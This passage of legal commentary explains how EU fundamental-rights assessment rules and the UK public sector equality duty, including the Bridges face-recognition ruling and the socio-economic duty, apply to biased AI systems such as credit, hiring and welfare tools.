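Article 27 allows evidence about structure, so a bank could record that its model relies on wealth that one group had little chance to accumulate. But the article does not mention structural discrimination, set a limit on unequal results or require the authority's approval. A short, superficial assessment might satisfy it. The timetable has also been a problem. The act originally applied these duties from August 2, 2026, but the European Commission's digital omnibus of November 2025 proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for systems such as hiring and credit tools.

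In the United Kingdom, section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 places a broader duty on public bodies. They must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. Advancing equality includes removing or minimizing disadvantages connected with a protected characteristic. A public body must therefore consider disadvantage that it did not cause, even if no one has been found responsible for it.

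The Court of Appeal applied the public sector equality duty to AI in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020). The police had used live face recognition on crowds without checking whether the software made more errors for women or ethnic minorities. For commercial reasons, the manufacturer would not disclose its training data. The court did not find that the software was biased, but held that the police had broken the law by failing to take reasonable steps to find out. A public body in Britain therefore cannot use a vendor's secrecy as a reason not to investigate.

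The duty to have "due regard" requires public bodies to consider equality but does not require them to achieve it. A council that carefully studied a welfare model's unequal effects and decided to use it anyway could comply, although the decision might still be indirect discrimination. The duty also covers only protected characteristics, which do not include poverty. Section 1 of the same act addresses this gap by requiring certain public bodies to consider how their strategic decisions could reduce inequalities caused by socio-economic disadvantage. Scotland brought this duty into force in 2018 and Wales in 2021.
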